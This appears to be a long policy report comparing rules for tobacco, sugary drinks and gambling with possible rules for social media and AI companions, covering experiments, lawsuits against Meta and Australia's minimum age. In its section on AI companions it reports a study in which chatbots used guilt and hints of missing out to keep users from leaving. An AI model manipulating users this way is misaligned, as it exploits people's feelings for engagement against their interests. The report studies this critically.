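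The best-known trial, by the psychologist Eric Donny and colleagues (2015), gave 840 smokers free cigarettes for six weeks. By the end, smokers given ordinary cigarettes smoked about 21 or 22 a day, while those given cigarettes with 0.4 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco smoked 15, without signs of puffing harder to compensate. In a later 20-week trial with 1,250 smokers, cutting nicotine to the same level immediately reduced exposure to toxic chemicals more than cutting it gradually, but more people in the immediate group dropped out.

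Urine tests suggested that most people given the weakest cigarettes in the first trial also smoked ordinary ones, which makes the results hard to apply to a national rule. If shops stopped selling ordinary cigarettes, the effect could be larger than in the trials because ordinary cigarettes would be harder to get, or smaller if illegal sellers supplied them. The FDA expected nearly 13 million smokers to quit or switch to other products within a year, but a six-week trial is far from enough to establish that.

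The proposal would also reduce the pleasure of people who smoke by considered choice. The unbiased smoker in the earlier example, with a pleasure of 30, would lose most of it. The FDA replies that these smokers could get nicotine from other products, but that doesn't help someone who likes cigarettes in particular.

The FDA took public comments until September 2025, and there is no sign yet of a final rule. If it issues one, manufacturers would have two years to comply. They would probably sue, arguing that a limit of 0.7 milligrams amounts to requiring zero nicotine, which the Tobacco Control Act forbids the agency to do. New Zealand was the first country to pass a law requiring such a cut, but repealed it before it took effect.

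### Why cigarette packs have a minimum size

Tobacco law sets a minimum pack size, whereas New York's rule set a maximum cup size. Members of the WHO treaty agree to try to prohibit sales of single cigarettes and small packs, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all require at least 20 cigarettes in a pack. The rules differ because a portion cap is aimed at people who already drink cola and would finish a larger cup, while a minimum pack size makes it harder for teenagers with little money to buy cigarettes. If a pack of 20 costs £16, a pack of ten would cost about £8 and a single cigarette 80p.

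A minimum pack size makes it harder for some people to smoke less. The marketing researcher Klaus Wertenbroch (1998) found that some smokers bought cigarettes by the pack, even though cartons were cheaper per cigarette, to keep themselves from smoking too many. Smokers who rationed themselves with packs of ten can't do so once those packs are banned. Large packs can encourage people to smoke more, and Australian companies sold packs of 40 and 50 for years. In 2025 Australia began requiring every pack to contain exactly 20 cigarettes.

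### Taxes on sugary drinks

A government can tax drinks without deciding what size they should be. In *Ounces of Prevention*, Brownell and Frieden begin their case for such a tax by citing Adam Smith, who thought sugar, rum and tobacco "extremely proper subjects of taxation" because nearly everyone used them though nobody needed them. The tax's effect depends heavily on its design.

#### The British levy and reformulation

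The United Kingdom announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p a litre from 5 grams, and 24p a litre from 8 grams. (The rates have since risen with inflation.) A company with a 10-gram drink saved the whole 24p by cutting the sugar to 4.9 grams, but nothing by cutting it to 8.1. Many companies used the two-year delay to change their recipes.

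Scarborough and colleagues (2020) estimated that without the levy, 49% of the drinks it could cover would have had more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml by February 2019, compared with the actual 15%. Another study found that a year after the levy began, households were buying as much soft drink as expected but getting about 10% less sugar from it. Obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 8% lower than earlier trends predicted, but there was no such difference among boys, which is a reason for caution about the result for girls.

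Most people therefore consumed less sugar without paying the tax or buying less to drink, but some lost a taste they preferred. When the Scottish drink Irn-Bru cut its sugar from 10.3 grams to 4.7, fans stockpiled the old version and petitioned for its return. The maker later brought out a version with the original level of sugar, which people could buy at a higher price. From 2028 the government plans to lower the threshold to 4.5 grams and include sweetened milk drinks. Companies that cut their sugar to just below 5 grams would have to change their recipes again to avoid the tax.

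#### Mexico and Philadelphia

Mexico introduced a tax of one peso a litre on sugary drinks in January 2014, which raised prices by about 10%. *Impact of bottle size on in-home consumption of sugar-sweetened beverages* gives early figures showing that purchases fell 10% in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. A later analysis that adjusted for existing trends found smaller reductions, of about 5.5% in 2014 and 9.7% in 2015. The larger reduction in the second year suggests that people did not soon get used to the higher price. Bourquard and Wu cite a study that found little sign of Mexicans switching to other unhealthy drinks.

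Philadelphia has taxed sweetened drinks at 1.5 cents an ounce since January 2017. According to *Sugar-Sweetened and Diet Beverage Consumption in Philadelphia*, the city introduced the tax to pay for nursery education and parks and did not mention health. The city also taxes diet drinks, which raises more money but gives companies no reason to remove sugar and customers no reason to switch to diet versions.

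Sales of taxed drinks in the city's large chain stores fell by 51% in the first year, according to Roberto and colleagues (2019). Higher sales just outside the city offset about a quarter of the fall, leaving a net reduction of 38%. Shopping across the border, which is easiest for people with cars, gets around a tax in the same way that buying a second cup gets around a size limit. *Evaluation of the sugar-sweetened beverage tax in Oakland, United States, 2015–2019* compared Oakland, California, with nearby Richmond and found that purchases fell by 26.8%, with no significant rise across the border. Two of Oakland's neighbours, Berkeley and Albany, have taxes of their own, so some of the nearest shops offered no saving.

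#### How high, and who pays

In *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019), Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky estimated the best tax on sugary drinks in the United States. They surveyed households about their nutrition knowledge and self-control, then compared their purchases with those of people who knew as much as a dietitian and had no trouble with self-control. They concluded that the average household would buy roughly a third less if it had that knowledge and self-control. Adding the cost to others through shared health spending, they put the best nationwide tax at 1 to 2.1 cents an ounce. The best tax for a city is lower, because some of its residents will shop elsewhere.

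The estimate relies on people judging their own self-control accurately, and on dietitians, the comparison group, liking sugar as much as everyone else. Dietitians may like cola less, in which case part of the third reflects preference and the tax should be lower.

Critics object that such a tax is regressive, meaning that it takes a larger share of income from poor people. In purely financial terms, they are right. The poorest American households buy about twice as much sugary drink per adult as the richest. Suppose a poor adult drinks 100 litres a year and a rich one 50, and a tax of 50 cents a litre makes each cut back by a quarter. The poor adult then pays $37.50 in tax and the rich one $18.75. If the government splits the revenue equally between them, each gets back about $28, which leaves the poor adult paying over $9 more than they receive.

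Supporters reply that health matters as well as money. If poor households underestimate the harm more, as Allcott and colleagues found, they also gain more from drinking less. The government can also spend the revenue where it helps them most, as Philadelphia set out to do with nursery places. But this reply relies on averages, and the people O'Donoghue and Rabin worried about keep drinking as much as before, so they pay the full tax without any health benefit. The British design is better for them because a reformulated drink contains less sugar whether or not the customer responds to prices. A size cap also avoids the objection because it isn't a tax. Research described in the Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *NYC-Style Cap on Soda Size Would Target the Overweight, Not the Poor* suggests that the burden of a 16-ounce limit would depend more on weight than on income.

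### Taxing a product that is free

Most social media is free to use, so there is no price for a tax to raise. Governments could instead tax companies for each user. In 2025 Chicago's mayor proposed charging them 50 cents a month for every active user in the city above the first 100,000. That would raise money, but a company would owe the same amount however long each user spent on its service, so the tax would give it no reason to reduce that time.

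A tax on advertising revenue would reduce, but not remove, a company's incentive to make its feed more absorbing. Suppose an extra minute of scrolling earns the company 1p from advertisers and costs it 0.2p to provide. After a 50% tax on that revenue, the minute still yields a profit of 0.3p, but a change that adds a billion minutes is worth £3 million instead of £8 million. Existing taxes are far too low to have this effect. Britain's digital services tax, which is meant to raise money, takes only 2% of revenue.

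A tax on time could copy the British sugar levy. If the company owed nothing for a user's first hour each day and 1p for every minute after that, it would lose 0.2p on each extra minute and would probably redesign the product so that fewer people went past the hour. But time is a poor measure of harm, unlike sugar, which is the harmful part of a sugary drink. The tax would treat an hour's video call with a grandparent like an hour of scrolling. Companies would also have to track people closely enough to add up their time across devices.

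AI companions sold by subscription have a price that a government could tax. But with a flat monthly fee, as with free refills, another hour costs subscribers nothing extra. The tax would discourage some people from subscribing but wouldn't limit how much the rest talk. Companies might also respond by offering a free version with advertising, which would remove the cost of starting. Tobacco law sets minimum pack sizes to try to keep that cost from falling too low.

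American companies could also argue that a tax aimed at them is unconstitutional. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because it singled out the press and fell mostly on a few large papers. A tax on a handful of social media companies would look similar, and a court that regards feeds as speech could require the government to show much more than a rational basis for it.

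## How far social media and AI companions resemble tobacco, sugar and gambling

A social media feed carries speech, as a newspaper does, but its software chooses whatever will keep users there, which makes it a little like a slot machine. An AI companion generates the speech itself. Whether the older rules suit these technologies depends on which features of tobacco, sugary drinks and gambling justified those rules.

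| Property | Tobacco | Sugary drinks | Gambling | Social media | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Kills up to half of long-term users | Moderate, builds up over years | Ruinous for a small minority | Small on average, perhaps serious for some | Unknown; lawsuits blame chatbots for several suicides |
| Certainty of harm | Settled | Strong for weight, teeth and type 2 diabetes | Strong | Disputed | Little evidence yet |
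| Measurable dose | Cigarettes, nicotine | Grams of sugar | Money lost | Hours, a poor measure | Hours or messages, also poor |
| Dependence | Physical, with withdrawal | Habit and cravings | A recognised disorder | Self-control problems, no recognised disorder | Reports of attachment, few experiments |
| Appeal to children | Most smokers start in their teens | From early childhood | Mostly illegal for them, but visible in sport | Very high | High among teenagers |
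| Company knowledge | Extensive, and concealed for decades | Trade group secretly paid for research in the 1960s | Records of customers' online bets | Internal research, now partly public | Chat records, mostly private |
| Benefits to users | Pleasure, relief from craving | Taste | Excitement | Contact, news, an audience | Comfort, advice |
| Price | Per pack | Per drink | Expected losses | Usually none | None, or a monthly fee |
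| Is it speech? | No | No | Mostly no | At least partly | Unsettled |

Tobacco, sugar and gambling also differ in how much harm they do. Governments tax sugary drinks although cola is far less dangerous than cigarettes, and they limit gambling stakes although most gamblers come to no serious harm. A technology therefore doesn't have to be as harmful as tobacco to justify some restriction, but severe restrictions need better evidence.

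### How much harm, and to whom

Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, and nobody has found an effect of that size for social media. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in Britain and the United States, and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. People who regard concern about such technology as a moral panic often cite this result. Orben has also pointed to earlier alarms, including an American paediatrician's conclusion in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film.

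A figure as low as 0.4% is compatible with serious harm to a few people. If heavy use lowered the well-being of 2 in every 100 teenagers by 0.45 standard deviations and did not affect the other 98, it would explain about 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In a country with 5 million teenagers, 100,000 would be noticeably worse off. But the figure is equally consistent with a tiny effect on everyone, or with no effect if unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

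In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a review for *Nature* that most of the evidence is correlational. She added that studies that follow teenagers over time and find a link tend to show that those who already have mental health problems use social media more than their peers, or use it differently.

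The dose is also harder to define than for the older products. A laboratory can test one can of cola and know what is in every other can of that brand, but two teenagers who each spend an hour on Instagram see different things. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, rejects the comparison with cigarettes partly for this reason. She cites the states' allegation that Meta, which owns Instagram, collected data on users' behaviour and interests and let advertisers use it to target them. Personalisation makes the product potentially worse than a cigarette for someone vulnerable, but also harder to regulate with a single numerical limit.

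### An experiment on self-control

Social media most clearly resembles tobacco in that many people use it more than they want to. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, which they describe in *Digital addiction* (2026). Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists call all of this social media, although people use browsers for many other things.

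"Digital Addiction", a 2022 paper by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, defines addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today increases the desire for it later, and a self-control problem means that people plan to cut down and then don't. Becker and Murphy's rational addict has the habit but no self-control problem, so Allcott and his colleagues needed to test for each.

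To test whether using the apps is habit-forming, researchers offered a randomly chosen group of users $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than people who never received the offer.

To test self-control, researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the tool blocked the app once the user reached it. Setting a limit was optional, and 89% of the group did so. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and people were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. This is the same kind of evidence as that from the smokers who tore up dollar bills, but from a much larger experiment.

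The economists then used these results in a model of how people choose, and calculated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is nearly double the 16% reduction that the limits achieved. Part of the gap presumably arises because people misjudge how much help they need, as the original paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggests that they are partly unaware of their self-control problems. The 16% was measured directly, while the 31% depends on the model's accuracy.

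Self-control problems also vary widely between people. They added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Any uniform limit would therefore restrict many people who would gain little from it, just as a cigarette tax burdens smokers who have no self-control problem.

The participants were adults with an average age of 34, recruited through Facebook advertisements before short videos were as widespread as they are now. Results for those under 30 were similar, but the experiment included nobody under 18, the group most new laws are meant to protect. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, and they expect a tool offered without guidance to have a smaller effect.

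People paid to use the apps less reported slightly higher well-being (by 0.09 standard deviations), mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. A period of at most six weeks may be too short to show a larger benefit, but the measured gain is not comparable to the years of life that a smoker gains by quitting.

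Allcott and colleagues estimate that this overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans. If these figures are right, social media is a valuable product that people use somewhat too much.

### Paying for everyone to leave

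Researchers usually estimate a platform's value to its users by asking how much someone would have to be paid to leave while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this comparison is wrong if being the only person left out is unpleasant.

In 2023 researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students first named a price for quitting on their own, then one for quitting when the other participants at their university had also been offered money to quit. Finally, they said what value they placed on having every participant's account deactivated, including their own. The researchers told them that this mass deactivation would go ahead if two thirds of the students at their university signed up.

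| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when others are paid to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using it and would be about $79 worse off leaving alone, because they would miss what their friends were sharing and lose whatever they enjoyed about the app. They therefore stay unless paid the $55 difference, even though they would pay $24 for TikTok to disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The students most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying.

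Tobacco offers no close parallel to a product market trap. Smokers may find it harder to quit when their friends smoke, but non-smokers do not generally wish they smoked because everyone else does. The case for protecting informed adult smokers from themselves depends on their making a mistake, but a product market trap can catch people who are fully informed and have perfect self-control. Each chooses correctly given what the others do, so a restriction would give them something they want but cannot get by acting alone. Users impose the harm on anyone who leaves, which makes it an externality, and even a government that respected every individual's preferences would have a reason to address it.

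The samples may overrepresent people who dislike the platforms, because only 57% of the students who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of the mass deactivation happening at about 45%, so some may not have taken the question seriously. But those who thought it more likely were more eager for everyone to leave. In the same experiment with map apps, students overwhelmingly wanted to keep the apps, so the method does not automatically produce hostility to technology.

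Most of the Instagram users would not pay to remove it, so a rule that helped the others would take away something the majority values. The experiment tested removing a platform altogether, so it provides little evidence about milder rules such as a daily limit. It suggests that restricting a whole group may help where individual restrictions fail. A parent who bans one child from Instagram may leave that child worse off than a law covering all children would, a point that supporters of age limits such as Australia's emphasise.

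The trap also affects how to interpret experiments in which people leave one at a time, because the results include the effect of being left out. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) avoided this problem by studying Facebook's spread from one American college to the next, starting in 2004. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations, close to the improvement that individuals report when they cut down. Early Facebook had no phone app and, for most of that period, no feed, so the findings may not apply well to TikTok. But the study is some of the best evidence that social media can harm mental health rather than just attract people who are already unhappy.

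### What is known about AI companions

The trap argument is much weaker for AI companions. Most conversations with them are private, so someone who doesn't use one misses little of what friends are doing. The case for restriction therefore depends mainly on users' problems with self-control and on the vulnerability of the young, as it does for tobacco. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, 72% of teenagers said they had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly.

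OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million out of about 800 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and the rate is probably higher for dedicated companion apps.

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, used a language model to find 8,207 exchanges between people and AI companions in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. The model sorted the exchanges by the role the companion played and marked any signs of behavioural addiction. The most common roles were friend (36%) and romantic partner (31%). Exchanges with companions in the romantic role often showed mood modification (38%), meaning that people used the chatbot to manage their feelings, and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to people's lives was more common when the companion acted as a coach (25%) or guardian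 (19%).

These percentages do not measure how many users are addicted. People who post about their companions are unusual users, and the researchers took only the more popular posts from one of the largest communities. They also set a low threshold for signs of addiction. They counted two in a post by someone who wrote that sending their AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito had left them blushing and distracted at work. The result about coaches is just as hard to interpret, because a coaching chatbot may disrupt people's lives, or people whose lives are already in disorder may be more likely to look for one.

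Experiments can separate cause from correlation, but only for factors that researchers assign at random. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to delay the user, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. The manipulative replies led to up to 14 times more engagement afterwards than a plain goodbye did.

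The extra engagement came mostly from curiosity and anger, with no sign that people enjoyed themselves more, so it would be a mistake to treat time spent as evidence of benefit here. But people send few messages after saying goodbye, so 14 times as many can still be a short exchange, and the experiment did not test whether anyone became dependent. Some of the tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, which gives companies a reason to avoid the crudest ones.

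Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (2025) ran a longer trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it most ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation and whether people typed or used one of two voices. Participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as easily as the reverse, though many news reports treated heavy use as the cause.

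The differences between the assigned groups are better evidence, but they were small and mixed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. The trial could not show whether having a chatbot is better than having none, because everyone in it had one. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would need to pay a random group to cut down, as Allcott and colleagues did for social media.

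In other experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. Cigarettes also relieve distress, but nicotine withdrawal causes much of that distress. A lonely person who comes to rely on a companion may be losing the motivation to find friends, or may have had little chance of finding any.

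The people who build AI systems seem to be giving little attention to threats to users' thinking or mental health. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 published in 2025, only 10 dealt with these threats, and the search found just two on addiction. Psychologists publish elsewhere, so the total is higher. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that chatbots should encourage users to disengage, but doubt that companies will do this without regulation, since they have no financial reason to.

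### From personal responsibility to lawsuits

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues in *Unwired* (2023) that people cannot limit their screen time by themselves. She thinks screen-time tools and family rules encourage users to blame themselves for habits that companies designed their products to create. She says the tobacco industry also benefited for decades from the belief that smoking was purely a matter of personal responsibility. She wants lawsuits and legislation to force companies to change their designs, and considers children the most promising place to start.

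The 16% reduction from voluntary limits partly answers Bernstein by showing that self-help can work, but the tool used to set those limits came with guidance and blocked the apps. Shahid reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified in 2026 that the company had struggled to get teenagers to choose its "Take a Break" feature. A company that profits from longer use also has little reason to make such a tool effective.

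For about four decades after the first lawsuits in the 1950s, cigarette companies paid no damages to the smokers who sued them, largely because jurors thought smokers had chosen the risk. Internal documents helped to change this by shifting attention to what the companies had hidden from smokers. In 1963 a lawyer for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson had written that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The leaked memo became public soon afterwards, and a lawsuit by Minnesota then forced the industry to hand over millions of pages of documents.

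Lawyers suing social media companies have followed the same approach. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Meta (then called Facebook), leaked research in which the company told its staff that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure was based on self-reports from girls who already had concerns about their bodies. Court filings released in November 2025 described a more rigorous internal project, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say Meta suppressed the result, while Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed.

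Meta's documents are less damaging than the tobacco ones. Brown & Williamson's lawyer admitted a fact that the industry publicly denied for another three decades. The findings of Meta's project were consistent with an experiment published in 2020, in which Allcott and other economists found that people who left Facebook for four weeks felt slightly better. Meta's documents are better evidence of how the company responded to signs of harm than of how large the harm is. The company's response still matters in court, because a company can be negligent if it ignores a risk it knows about.

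#### The Los Angeles verdict

The first social media addiction case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or KGM, who said that becoming addicted as a child had worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the Los Angeles jury decided in March 2026 that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

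Section 230, a provision of American law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The companies repeatedly objected that this was really a complaint about content. In June the judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube had also argued at the trial that it is not social media.

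A verdict about one person is weak evidence about teenagers in general. If smokers get lung cancer 20 times as often as non-smokers, smoking accounts for 19 out of 20 cases among smokers, so a jury can be fairly sure that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. If heavy social media use raised the risk of depression by half, it would account for only one in three cases among heavy users. Kaley's jury heard evidence about her specifically, so it did not have to rely on averages, and it needed to find only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor. Other juries could reasonably reach different conclusions in the thousands of similar cases still pending.

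#### New Mexico

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state. The jurors decided that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden evidence of adults sexually exploiting children on its services. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered Meta to make changes for children in the state, including warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. Meta said it would appeal. The penalties came to $942 million, less than six days of the company's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) put at about $60 billion.

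The pollution comparison is imperfect, because a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, while Biedscheid was mostly concerned with Meta's own users. It would better fit the product market trap, where the harm falls on people who stay out. Biedscheid also declined to restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendation algorithms, the features critics consider most addictive, reasoning that Meta's competitors use them too and a rule for Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage. A court can't avoid this problem in a lawsuit against one company, but a law covering the whole industry would.

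New Mexico won a much larger sum in a separate case in October 2026. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about matters such as privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, each with a penalty of up to $5,000, but the judge reduced the total from a possible $219 billion. The case was about deception, so it is not evidence that Facebook is addictive. But it suggests that a state may win more money by proving that a company misled people than by proving that its product made them ill. Deception was also central to the case against tobacco companies.

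### Speech, and a settlement that avoids the question

Social media services deal in speech, unlike cigarettes and cola. Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, argues that this difference makes lawsuits like New Mexico's dangerous, because judges are using public nuisance law to redesign the services. The US Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, but left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Using software to choose posts that hold someone's attention seems less like an editor's judgement than deciding to remove hate speech, though most feeds involve both.

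The legal position of AI companions is even less clear. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a companion chatbot's output as speech. Other judges may disagree, since people receive words and ideas from chatbots. Makers of companions have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than social networks do, because their own systems produce the harmful messages.

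Meta avoided a ruling on some of these questions by settling. On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in California, it reached an agreement with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and Washington, D.C. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion and restrict teenagers' use, without admitting wrongdoing. Individuals and school districts can still sue. Many commentators called the agreement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment, after the 1998 settlement with the cigarette companies. Like those companies, Meta accepted limits that the First Amendment might have prevented a legislature from imposing.

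About $5 billion of the money and some stricter limits depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent obligations. This condition makes commercial sense for Meta, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can move to TikTok. It also makes sense for teenagers caught in a product market trap, who gain more if everyone cuts down together. But Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, objects that Meta is in effect paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, and says she has found no precedent for this. The tobacco settlement is a fairly close one, since states stood to lose some of their payments if they did not pass laws that raised costs for manufacturers outside the agreement.

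TikTok made a similar deal with Alabama a month later. It will pay the state $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Alabama therefore has a financial interest in persuading other states to accept TikTok's terms, even if those states could get stricter limits by going to trial.

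## Minimum ages for social media and AI companions

A legal minimum age binds every company it covers, whereas the settlements with Meta and TikTok bind other companies only if they agree. In December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media services. Three months later, most children who had held accounts still had one, often because the companies had not checked their ages.

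### From the shop counter to the account

Age limits on tobacco don't inconvenience most adults, because a shop assistant can see that a 50-year-old is an adult and sell them cigarettes without asking for proof of age. A website's operator can't see its users, so it has to check everyone in some way to find the children, which takes a little of every adult's time or privacy.

A teenager buying cigarettes risks being refused at every purchase, but one who gets past a single online age check may keep the account for years. However, the company can keep looking for signs of a user's age and close the account at any time, whereas a shop cannot take back cigarettes it has sold.

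Regulators have a handful of large platforms to inspect, instead of thousands of shops, but a child can get an account if any one platform fails to block them. Suppose ten platforms each keep out 80% of the under-16s who try to join, and their mistakes are unrelated. A child who tries all ten has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ chance, or about 89%, of getting at least one account.

Finally, an online age check creates data. A shop assistant looks at a driving licence and hands it back, but a website may receive a copy. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had used to review age appeals. To limit this risk, Australian law requires platforms to offer an alternative to government identity documents and to destroy the information they collect for a check once they have used it.

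### Methods of age assurance and their errors

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. For years, platforms usually just asked. A 1998 US law requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13, so most platforms set their minimum age at 13, though they seldom enforced it. Australia's online safety regulator found that many services required only a self-declared age at sign-up in the first half of 2024 (eSafety, 2025). One false answer can get a child past age limits for years. A 10-year-old who claimed to be 13 in 2022 was 14 in 2026, but their account gave their age as 17.

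The table shows how often Australian teenagers encountered each method. It covers under-16s who were still using restricted platforms about three months after the law began. The figures come from a University of Newcastle survey reported in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Main weakness | Met by ages 12–13 | Met by ages 14–15 |
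|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in an age | Children can lie | 24% | 39% |
| Estimating age from a selfie | Frequent errors close to the limit | 13% | 27% |
| A parent's permission | Some parents help children get round the limit | 12% | 13% |
| Photo of an identity document | Sensitive data; some people have no document | 5% | 11% |
| Bank card details | Children can borrow a card | 1% | 2% |

Companies can also infer age from a user's friends, posts and habits. Users may not notice this, so surveys cannot easily measure how common it is. Inference spares most adults from having to prove their age, but it relies on tracking that the companies' critics already dislike. When most users are adults, even a small error rate affects many of them. Wrongly flagging 2% of 20 million adults, for example, would send 400,000 of them to a second check.

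In an Australian government trial in 2025, face scans estimated school students' ages to within 18 months in about 85% of cases. If the errors follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of roughly one year. Software that lets in anyone who appears to be 16 or older would then admit about 31% of children aged fifteen and a half and reject about 16% of people who have just turned 17. With a pass mark of 18, it would admit under 1% of the younger group but reject 84% of the 17-year-olds, who would have to prove their age in another way. British tobacco shops accept the same trade-off when they ask everyone who looks under 25 for identification.

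Individual errors can be much larger than this calculation suggests. Michael West Media's *Social media ban’s cultural shift could take generation* reports that an Australian researcher heard from a 13-year-old whom an age check had judged to be 34.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

The Australian parliament passed its law in November 2024. The main duty, which took effect on 10 December 2025, requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, considered that the duty applied to Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. It told them that relying on self-declared age would not be enough, but the law lets each company choose its method. A court can fine a company up to A$49.5 million.

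As with the British tobacco ban, the duty falls on the supplier. Children face no penalty for having an account, and neither do parents who help them. The law covers accounts rather than viewing, so a 12-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in. The law requires only reasonable steps, so a platform does not automatically break it each time a child manages to open an account.

#### Counting accounts

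eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) announced a large early effect. The companies had removed access to those accounts in the first half of December 2025, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 16. Many must have been duplicates or accounts that nobody used.

Meta reported almost a year later that it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts under the law, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The figure is evidence that Meta acted, but it leaves out the accounts Meta failed to find and counts a child more than once if they open a new account and lose that too. Researchers have to ask children to learn how many still have accounts.

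#### The official evaluation

The largest study so far is eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped to design. Researchers surveyed 4,121 children and their parents just before the law took effect, then surveyed about a quarter of them again in March and April 2026. The comparison covers the 803 children who were still under 16.

The share of children with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Account ownership fell on YouTube (33.2% to 23.3%), TikTok (28.2% to 21.7%) and Snapchat (28.6% to 23.3%), while the small declines on Instagram and Facebook could have been due to chance. Use fell less than account ownership, from 85.9% to 81.5%, because many children watched without an account or used someone else's. Children reported using social media as often as before.

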